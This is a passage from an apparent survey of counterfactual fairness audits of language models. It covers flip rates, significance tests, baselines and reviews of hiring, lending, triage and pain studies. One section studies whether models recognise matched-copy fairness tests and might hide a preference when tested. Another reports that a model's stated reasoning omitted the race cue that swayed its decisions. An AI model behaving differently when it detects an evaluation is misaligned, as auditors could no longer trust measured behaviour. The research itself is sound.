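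Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures make 120 tests. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the researchers divided the 5% threshold by 12 for each group of 12 tests. Only five of the 120 results were significant at this stricter threshold, all for colourful language on the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

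With only 100 descriptions and such a strict threshold, the experiment could easily have missed a small gender effect. The smaller model also answered "yes" to 99 of the 100 questions about tests and specialists, which left almost no room for flips. Even the five positive results are a little doubtful, because colourful edits often changed more than half of the tokens and some paraphrases changed far fewer, which made the baseline easier to exceed.

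The same method did find a gender bias in a larger experiment. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked it to name each person's profession. They measured its preference by the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". They then fitted the equation

Δ = βd + error,

where Δ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was −0.485. If the model had been undecided about a man, making him a woman would have lowered its probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

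But the log-odds typically lay 15 to 20 units from their average, so a shift of half a unit almost never changed the answer. The gender swap changed the answer for only about 31 more people than the paraphrase did, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller sample of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 still showed a statistically significant shift in log-odds, but the difference in changed answers was no longer significant.

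### Running the same prompt again

Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To measure how often this happens, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented patients in *Instability Floors* and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. On average, two runs on the same patient disagreed about a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

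A tester can often reduce this variation by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely next word every time. At this setting, three of four models run on the researchers' own computer gave identical answers in every run, but a model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. If the real system runs at a higher temperature, testing at 0 means testing a different system from the one people will use.

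Rerunning a prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output, whereas a baseline edit, such as a paraphrase, also measures the model's sensitivity to wording. In the MedPerturb experiment, the edit changed the answers more than reruns did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrasing, although the two comparisons used somewhat different statistics.

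Randomness also hides small group effects from the flip rate. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p to one version of a prompt and q to the other. The chance that the two answers differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the chance that two runs of the first version disagree plus the chance that two runs of the second disagree. So the expected flip rate is the average rerun rate plus the *square* of the group effect.

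For example, suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller to a man 60% of the time and to an otherwise identical woman 50% of the time. If each prompt is run twice, the two answers differ 48% of the time for the man and 50% for the woman, an average of 49%. The flip rate, which is how often the man's answer differs from the woman's, is 50%. The ten-point disadvantage for women therefore raises the flip rate only one point above that average. A tester who reran only the woman's prompt would see no excess, because her own answers also differ 50% of the time.

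The direction of the flips is more informative. In 30% of pairs, only the man gets the painkiller (0.6 × 0.5), and in 20% only the woman does (0.4 × 0.5).

### Counting flips in each direction

The table shows two invented lenders. The tester has made a male and a female version of each of 200 applications.

| Result for the pair | Lender A | Lender B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions approved | 120 | 120 |
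| Both versions refused | 68 | 68 |
| Only the man approved | 6 | 12 |
| Only the woman approved | 6 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 6% | 6% |
| Approval rate for men | 63% | 66% |
| Approval rate for women | 63% | 60% |
| McNemar's test | p = 1 | p = 0.0005 |

McNemar's test uses only the flips, the pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. If sex gives neither version an advantage overall, each flip is as likely to favour the man as the woman. All 12 of Lender B's flips favoured the same sex. The probability of that happening by chance is 2 ÷ 2¹² = 0.0005, so luck is a poor explanation. With 12 flips, at least ten have to favour the same sex for p to fall below 0.05.

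Random variation in the model's answers makes the test less sensitive but doesn't invalidate it, because without a group effect the variation is equally likely to push a pair either way. In the painkiller example, a tester would need about 390 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. The pairs also have to be independent, so 20 runs of one application can't replace 20 different applications. The test can't separate sex from anything else that always changes with it, such as the marital status that "Mrs" implies.

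A high p-value doesn't show that lender A is unbiased either. The lender may favour men who apply for business loans and women who apply for mortgages, in which case the two effects cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem with 300 cases. When changing the group always shifted the probability of "yes" by ten percentage points in the same direction, a paired test detected the effect in 94% of simulations. When the direction alternated from case to case, the test detected it in only 5%, about the rate of false alarms, although the flip rate was close to 12% in both. Running the test separately for each type of case can reveal opposing effects, as long as the tester chooses the types in advance.

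It also helps to report flips in each direction separately. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), a study of gender bias in fake-news detection, does this with a conditional flip rate, which is the number of flips away from a label divided by the number of inputs that first received it. For lender B, 12 of the 132 approved men (9%) would lose approval as women, while none of the 120 approved women would lose it as men.

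Real models differ in the same way as the two lenders. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 descriptions of emergency patients based on hospital records, swapped each patient's gender and first name, and asked models to assign one of five levels of urgency. The table shows three of the five models they tested.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | 95% interval |
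| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.90 to 2.44 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.03 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

DeepSeek had the lowest flip rate of the three but the clearest bias. About 765 of its flips gave the woman lower priority and about 355 gave the man lower priority, a net disadvantage for women in 4.4% of pairs. Nemotron had nearly four times as many flips, but they almost balanced, leaving a net disadvantage for men in about 1.8% of pairs. Most of its flips may come from instability. Young and Matthews measured how often answers changed on a rerun only for Gemini-3-Flash (0.4% of the time), not for Nemotron.

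A tester who ignores direction can also dismiss a group effect too quickly. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about important decisions. Describing a person as Black instead of White raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 group comparisons, including this one, differed significantly from the effect of paraphrases. But those tests compared only the size of the changes. Paraphrases could change the answers just as much, but raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others, so that their average effect is near zero. A consistent shift towards "yes" would still be a group effect, so these comparisons also need a test of direction.

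### Comparing more than two groups

Many audits score the same applicant under several names and report the gap between the highest and lowest score. With six names, for example, the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart than two scores would be, even if the names have no effect. The difference between two runs of one prompt therefore tends to underestimate how much of the gap is noise.

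The expected gap follows from a simple observation. Take any score x, and let F(x) be the chance that a single answer falls below it. The gap between the lowest and highest of k answers covers x unless all k fall below x or all k fall above it. The chance that it covers x is therefore 1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ, and adding this up over all values of x gives the expected gap:

E(gap) = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx.

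If every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among k independent answers is 100(k − 1) ÷ (k + 1), which is 33 points for two answers and 71 for six. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.128 standard deviations for two answers and 2.534 for six, which is about 2.25 times as large.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, two answers differ with probability 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 18%. Six answers are not all the same with probability 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶, or 47%.

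| Number of answers | Expected gap in normal scores, relative to two answers | Chance of a mixed result if each answer is "yes" 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.82 | 34% |
| 6 | 2.25 | 47% |
| 10 | 2.73 | 65% |

*AgentFairBench*, a benchmark for decisions by language models, proves the general result, but an early draft made this mistake. The draft found that the gap among six groups was 2.4 times the difference between two runs and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. Without any group effect, the expected ratio is about 2.25. The remedy is to compare six groups with six runs of the same prompt, or to use the variation in a smaller number of runs to estimate the gap expected among six, as the current version does.

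### What AgentFairBench found

*AgentFairBench* has 48 short, invented profiles: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The profiles contain no names, pronouns or ages. The researchers made six versions of each by adding a different name for each combination of White, Black or Hispanic with male or female. The model makes a yes-or-no decision and gives a score for each version without seeing the other five. The researchers also varied the instructions. In some prompts they told the model to decide immediately, to reason first or to imagine a panel discussion, and in others they allowed it to answer that more information was needed.

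The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, running most prompts two or three times. Their main results cover 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instruction. For each combination, they analysed both the size and the direction of the gap.

To measure the size of the effect, they divided the gap between the six names by the gap expected from noise among six answers. Across the 23 combinations with a usable noise estimate, the median ratio was 0.88. The ratio's 95% interval was entirely above 1 in only two combinations, both with Llama, and entirely below 1 in 11 others. Those 11 results are odd, because six names should produce at least as much variation as six runs with one name. The correction probably overestimates the noise somewhat, which would make real disparities harder to detect.

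To test whether scores consistently favored some groups over others, the researchers compared the six groups' average scores. They shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the gap between the highest and lowest group averages was at least as large as the real one. They couldn't use the gap within each profile for this test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change a profile's highest and lowest scores. Four of the 34 combinations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All four concerned hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. In one of them, Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

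Two combinations had unusually large gaps and four had a consistent order of groups, but none had both. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of five points and one group always loses two points. Noise alone produces an expected gap of about 12.7 points among six scores, so the loss hardly changes the gap. But the average of 48 scores (24 candidates, two runs each) has a standard error of 0.7 points, which makes a consistent two-point loss much easier to find.

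The evidence about White men's names is suggestive but limited. The benchmark used the same 24 candidates for all four models and only five names per group, so unusual profiles or names could have influenced all four results. The shuffling test shows that the groups differ, but not that the same group would score lowest in a new experiment. However, the pattern did recur among 12 candidates the researchers added later.

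No lending or triage result was significant. With 12 profiles and three runs, the benchmark had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations for one group, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. These results are therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect in lending or triage, but little evidence about a moderate one.

### Planting a known disparity

A test may find no disparity because it is unable to detect one. To check, testers can add a known disparity to the data or the model's outputs and see whether the test detects it.

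The software for *AgentFairBench* includes two artificial models: one takes 25 points off the score whenever the name belongs to a Black woman, and the other treats all names alike. The benchmark must report a disparity for the first and none for the second. This check can expose programming errors such as mixed-up group labels. It would also have caught the scaling mistake described in the section on tables, which makes the male and female copies of a dataset identical.

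But 25 points is more than nine times the largest of the four significant differences, so finding it doesn't show that the benchmark can detect a difference of two points. Yang and colleagues used a similarly easy check when they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far more often than after a paraphrase.

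A more useful check is to plant differences large enough to matter in practice. The tester can take scores from repeated runs of the same prompts, assign the group labels at random, subtract two points from one group and run the whole analysis. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the test would detect a two-point gap. The tester should also repeat it without subtracting anything, to measure the rate of false alarms. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of several sizes and reliably recovered the larger ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

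### Does instability excuse a flip?

Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan but would have approved the same application from a man. It would also have approved her if she had written "fairly" instead of "somewhat". One could object that the effect of the wording has no bearing on her complaint, because her application is a discriminatory instance under the definition in the first section, which makes no exception for models that also react to trivial wording. Similarly, an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex can't defend himself by showing that he rejects other people for their handwriting.

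A model that changes its answer as often after a trivial edit as after a change to the applicant's sex is unstable, which is a different fault from discrimination. For example, a lender might scramble the text of each application into a number and approve the application if the number is even. Changing the applicant's sex or moving a comma would each reverse about half the decisions, and men and women would get loans at the same rate. The decisions would be arbitrary for everyone, and removing the applicant's sex from the form wouldn't change that.

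The reply seems right about the overall flip rate if the flips have no consistent direction and are no more common than after a paraphrase, but it doesn't settle an individual complaint. Gender may matter every time for a few of the 137 medical questions whose answers changed with it, and an average over 919 questions would hide them. To check a single case, a tester could write 20 paraphrases of the woman's application and 20 of the man's. If the model refuses all of hers and approves all of his, the wording can't explain the difference.

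The more unstable a model is, the more discrimination its baseline can conceal. A lender could even make its flip rate look like ordinary variation by adding randomness to its decisions. Testers should therefore report the original flip rate next to the baseline, along with the number of flips in each direction, instead of publishing only the difference between the two rates. A high baseline can also be a problem in itself, because a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when someone rewords a sentence is too unreliable to diagnose any patient.

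## What these tests have found in language models that make decisions

Audits that swap the race or gender of an applicant, borrower or patient have reached opposite conclusions about whom language models favour. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, which became the DiscrimEval set mentioned in the previous section. Combining each decision with nine ages, five races and three genders gave 9,450 prompts. Compared with a 60-year-old white man, Claude was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people of other races, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. When the prompts used a name instead of stating race, the racial differences shrank, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically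 significant.

A year later, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found moderate race and gender disparities. Vohra and Ravikiran classify both studies as finding favouritism towards women and minorities. They also list three audits from 2024 that likewise judged applications one at a time but found penalties for minority applicants.

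Flawed test materials may account for some of the differences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the content of the DiscrimEval prompts varies systematically with the person's group, and that some prompts change a person's pronouns partway through. A language model generated the prompts, so that model's biases may have affected the results for Claude.

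### How the gap changed between models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with the same method, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. The 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the 2026 model showed no gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap.

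These gaps are smaller than the 3.2-percentage-point difference in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. A gap of 0.61 points amounts to about 150 decisions in 24,000 pairs, but only about two in an audit of 300 pairs, too few to distinguish from chance.

### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the surrounding prompt can create a gap. They gave language models real résumés from information technology workers under different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. When the prompt had little other context, the four open models had gaps of less than about two percentage points.

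The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

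Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that those passages don't explain the direction.

Some of the increase could come from a change in how many candidates the model accepts. If being Black raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.4, the chance of an interview rises from 50% to 60% for a borderline candidate, but only from 97% to 98% for a near-certain one. A context that makes more candidates borderline would therefore widen the gap in interview rates, and change who gets interviews, even if the effect of race on the log-odds stayed the same.

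The models' explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The gap also appeared when the researchers removed names from the résumés and instead listed membership of a college alumni group. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory), and models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also signal prestige or region, so the researchers tried to remove the signal of race inside the open models.

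To do this, they took texts about Black and White people and averaged the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1. During screening, they replaced each activation vector v with

v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. If the group averages lie at 2 and 4, every activation ends up at 3 along this direction, and the rest of the vector doesn't change. The researchers applied the same edit for gender.

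This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, including those in the college test. The direction came from the DiscrimEval texts, not from résumés with college names, so the reduction is fairly good evidence that the models were reacting to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

### Rating and ranking the same applications

Vohra and Ravikiran tested another explanation for the conflicting results, which is that audits put the question to models in different forms. On a benchmark about charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. The same might happen in other fields.

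The researchers took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from *AgentFairBench*. They put each profile under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders, which made 480 applications per field. Five models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. Two of the models have open weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3), and the other three are proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The full study took 40,726 requests.

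Before collecting any data, the researchers chose as their main question whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reverses between rating and ranking. They found no reversal. The change between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval includes a reversal as large as the one in the charity benchmark, so this result alone doesn't rule one out.

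They had also planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among positive results. The table shows some of the differences between Black and White applicants. A positive number means a higher rating or more approvals for Black applicants. The last column gives the smallest true difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting before the correction.

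| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | Detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, rating (points) | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.064 |
| Lending, rating (points) | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Triage, rating (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Hiring, yes or no (percentage points) | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0.5 |

The hiring difference is equivalent to one Black applicant in 21 getting an extra point. The lending result came close to passing the correction. Its interval implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, and the smallest of 36 p-values generally has to be below about 0.0014. In hiring, four of the five models gave Black applicants higher ratings on average, so a small advantage for them in ratings seems plausible. But when the researchers turned on reasoning for two models, the hiring difference fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

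Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, in which they assumed that the difference was at least as large as a chosen margin and checked whether the data ruled that out. The data rule it out at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides. They took their margins from the charity benchmark.

For hiring ratings, the interval reached 0.084 points, below the margin of 0.090, so the test only just excluded an advantage of the published size. The first sample of hiring rankings was too small. After seeing that result, the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications, which narrowed the interval enough to exclude differences of more than 0.052 positions, below the margin of 0.067.

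But the bound of 0.052 positions is for Black applicants, so it doesn't directly rule out a penalty for Asian applicants, who had a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions in the original charity benchmark. The ranking tests in lending and triage could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.

The order of the applications had a clearer effect than the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of any group on rankings was 0.049. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so either could really be the larger one. A tester who always listed White applicants first could still mistake the advantage of being listed first for racial bias.

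The researchers found a similar mistake in one of their own checks. After they reworded the rating instruction, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The program that assigned names had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

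### Why identical applications tie

A straightforward way to test a ranking for racial bias is to show the model four copies of one application under names associated with four races. Vohra and Ravikiran did this, allowing equal ranks, and every comparison ended in a tie. The ties could mean that race did not affect the models' rankings, or that the models detected the test and hid a preference.

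The researchers also tested groups of four copies of an application in which all the names suggested the same race and gender, and only an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, differed. These copies tied in every comparison too. Equal ranks are a sensible answer when four applications have the same content, so we can't tell from the ties how race would affect a choice between different candidates.

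The researchers therefore also used applications of four different quality levels. Across the set, each race appeared equally often at each level and in each position. No single prompt contained matched copies, but the researchers could still compare average ranks to see whether race made a difference. As a control, they built similar groups in which all four names were associated with the same race and gender.

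They also showed the models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the requests were for. One version of the question offered five possible answers, including a test of fairness, and the other was open-ended.

| Applications in the request | Ties | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same content, names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
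| Same content, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

Choosing from a list of answers made the models seem much better at recognizing disguised tests than they were. They chose "fairness test" for 74% of the control requests, which contained no racial comparison. When they answered without the list, they almost never described the disguised requests as fairness tests.

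Models usually recognize a comparison of matched copies as a test. This experiment can't show whether recognizing the test changes their answers, because every request that they readily recognized also contained identical applications, which would have tied anyway.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the original charity materials on their five models. The estimates had the same signs as the published effects, but both intervals included zero. The charity benchmark had forced the models to rank identical requests without ties, which may have produced part of the reversal.

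### Emergency triage

In their triage study, Young and Matthews found a consistent disadvantage for women in two of the five models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 2.15 flips against women for every flip against men. For patients with chest pain, its ratio was 9.1, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Gemini-3-Flash had a ratio of 1.34 overall, a net disadvantage for women in about 1.7% of pairs, and a ratio of 4.8 for chest pain.

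Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. Research on heart attack patients treated by human doctors has found that women have higher death rates than men, with the largest gap among younger patients. A tester who looked for bias only where doctors are known to have it could therefore miss this pattern.

The researchers also ran a "blind" version that removed each patient's name, age and gender. Nothing else differed within a pair, so the two blind texts should be identical. If they are, any flips between them come from instability, so the blind version unintentionally tests whether each of the five models gives the same answer when rerun on the same text.

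| Model | Flips after the gender swap | Flips between blind copies | Flips against women per flip against men, gender swap | Same ratio, blind copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

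DeepSeek changed its answer about as often between blind copies as when the gender was swapped, so its flip rate alone gives no sign of gender bias. But the flips between blind copies were balanced, while those after the gender swap went mostly against women. (Gemini's blind ratio of 1.22 comes from so few flips that it is compatible with no imbalance.) The comparison is imperfect because the blind prompt contains less information, which may make a model less stable.

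A group measure would also have missed DeepSeek's bias. Within each urgency level that the model assigned, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest gap among the five models.

Because the main test changed gender and first name together, Young and Matthews also changed each one separately in two models.

| Change | DeepSeek flips | DeepSeek ratio | Gemini flips | Gemini ratio |
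| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, changing only the gender put women at a disadvantage, and changing the name to match made the imbalance larger. The name-only swap was between names of the same gender, such as Keisha and Aaliyah, so it serves as a baseline and doesn't test the effect of a man's name against a woman's. The gender-only swap produced mismatches such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which may have weakened the signal.

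The researchers conclude that Gemini's bias appears only when name and gender change together. This is doubtful because they ran the separate swaps on a different server from the main test, and seem to have compared the results with the original answers from the first server. Differences between the servers could therefore have caused many of the flips, which would explain why changing one detail produced more flips than changing two.

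Telling the models to ignore demographics didn't reliably help. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano, whose flips now went more often against men. In Tamkin and colleagues' tests of Claude 2.0, however, a reminder that discrimination is illegal removed most of the measured differences.

### Pain and opioids

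The same two researchers found no comparable disadvantage in pain treatment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether reasoning was on. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. The researchers wrote six patient cases with help from a language model and took another 50 from an existing dataset by a clinician. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name.

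The researchers compared each version with the White man's version of the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 clinician-written cases, equivalence tests ruled out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids was weaker. In comparisons of how often a model offered an opioid, 229 of 238 ruled out a difference of ten percentage points, but only 170 ruled out a difference of five. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered opioids to at least 95% of White men, so no other group could be offered them much more often.

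Six differences remained when the correction was applied only within each configuration. All six favoured Black patients and appeared only when the prompt stated their race. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men.

The audit also shows how easily the content of the test cases can determine the result. The pilot cases included each patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copied ratings can't reveal bias in how a model assesses pain, so the researchers replaced them with descriptions of the patients' behaviour.

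Later, one version of Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. The researchers had used two names for White men, and the average difference was 0.133 points compared with Greg Baker but 0.010 compared with Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a difference between groups that came mostly from one name.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. One model recommended the high opioid dose for white men in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when it ran on a commercial server than when a compressed copy ran on the researchers' computer.

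### When the user belongs to the group

A chatbot can also treat some of its own users differently from others. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls equal treatment of users "first-person fairness", to distinguish it from fairness towards people the model is judging. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations, so the study examines whether its answers vary with the user's first name.

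Most requests to a chatbot have no yes-or-no answer that could flip. The study therefore looks mainly for differences in answer quality, such as accuracy, and differences that reinforce harmful stereotypes. Users can't easily detect either, because each sees only one version of the answer. Even a small tendency could matter across ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

Personal agents make choices on a user's behalf. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, told GPT-5.4 to act as people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. When the model had to choose between a formal and an informal channel, such as booking childcare through a website or texting the provider, it chose the formal one 39.9% of the time as Native American and Pacific Islander characters and 57.4% of the time as White, Black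 and Asian characters.

This experiment measures how a model expects members of a group to behave, rather than how it treats them. An agent with such expectations could still make worse choices for a user who doesn't fit them. The researchers found 506 situations with significant differences, but they searched for these situations and rewrote scenarios that didn't show a difference, so the number doesn't indicate how common such differences are.

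### Which disagreements the studies explain

The audits of decisions about other people differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Cue | Cases | Direction of the differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | stated or name | 70 scenarios | for women and non-white people, against older people |
| Karvonen and Marks | open and commercial models | name or college | 111 résumés | for Black people and women, mainly with added context |
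| Young and Matthews, triage | five models | gender and name | 9,346 patients | against women in two models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | five models from 2026 | name | 12 per field | none after correction |
| *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* | 17 models | stated or name | 56 patients | none across the study, six within models for Black patients |

Model date explains some of the conflict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used the same method throughout and still found that the direction of bias reversed between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models. The developer or the test materials must also matter, because in 2023 Claude 2.0 favoured non-white people while OpenAI's model favoured White applicants.

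The evidence is most direct for context, because Karvonen and Marks changed it while keeping the models and résumés the same. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts that didn't describe the employer, so the small differences they found are consistent with Karvonen and Marks's results for simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran's study doesn't show whether the newer models would produce a gap if the prompt described Meta.

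The way a prompt signals race may explain why some audits find more favourable treatment of minorities than other audits do. Racial differences in Claude 2.0's decisions were larger when the prompt stated race, and all six remaining differences in the pain audit came from prompts that stated it. Training may have taught models to be especially careful when a prompt mentions a protected attribute. But Tonneau and colleagues found that the direction of an effect can also depend on the cue, so stating race won't always help the minority group.

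The evidence on format is mixed. Switching from rating to ranking didn't reverse the results for Black job applicants in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. Asking for reasoning removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, but in triage it raised the flip rate in four of five models.

The results of the two medical audits conflict less than they seem to. Overall, DeepSeek-V3.1's triage decisions put women at a net disadvantage in 4.4% of pairs, and many of the pain audit's opioid comparisons couldn't rule out a difference that small. The pain audit also tested a newer DeepSeek model, and none of the six cases its researchers wrote involved chest pain, where the triage bias was strongest.

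The opposite results in the 2024 hiring audits remain unexplained. The studies used different models, applications, names and measures, so comparing their published results can't show which difference caused the disagreement. To find out, someone would have to rerun one study and change one of these at a time, for example by testing its applications and names on another study's models.

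## Why images need a generated counterpart

The audits in the previous section changed words, but many models also accept pictures. *PopResume* (2026), a study of résumé screening, added artificial profile photos that matched each applicant's demographic group. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the photos noticeably increased the group's direct effect on the score, meaning the effect that doesn't come through the rest of the résumé.

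To run a substitution test on a photo, the tester needs a second photo of the same person with a different race or sex. No camera can take that photo, so a generative model has to produce it. The test result then depends on both the model being tested and the model that generated the photo.

### No pixel holds the attribute

A table row has the form (z, u), where z is the protected value and u is everything else, so the tester can change z to z′ without changing u.

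A colour photo of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. A brown pixel may be part of dark skin, light skin in shadow or a wooden door. Viewers perceive race or sex from how thousands of pixels fit together.

For their image-testing tool DeepFAIT, Zhang and colleagues therefore use two functions. One, h, infers the attribute from the picture. The other, T, converts a picture from group A to group B and should preserve all other information. A model M is individually fair if there is no picture x with

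h(x) = A and M(x) ≠ M(T(x)).

T is itself a neural network and makes mistakes. Preserving "all other information" also requires specifying what that information is and how to measure each part of it. It includes age, expression, pose, lighting, background and whatever makes a face recognizable.

Tools for tables also rely on trying every value and on drawing random rows, which are both hard to apply to images. FairFace, a standard set of face photos, has seven race labels. If each converter handles two groups, covering every pair takes 21 converters. Random pixel values produce noise instead of faces, so DeepFAIT has to start from real photos.

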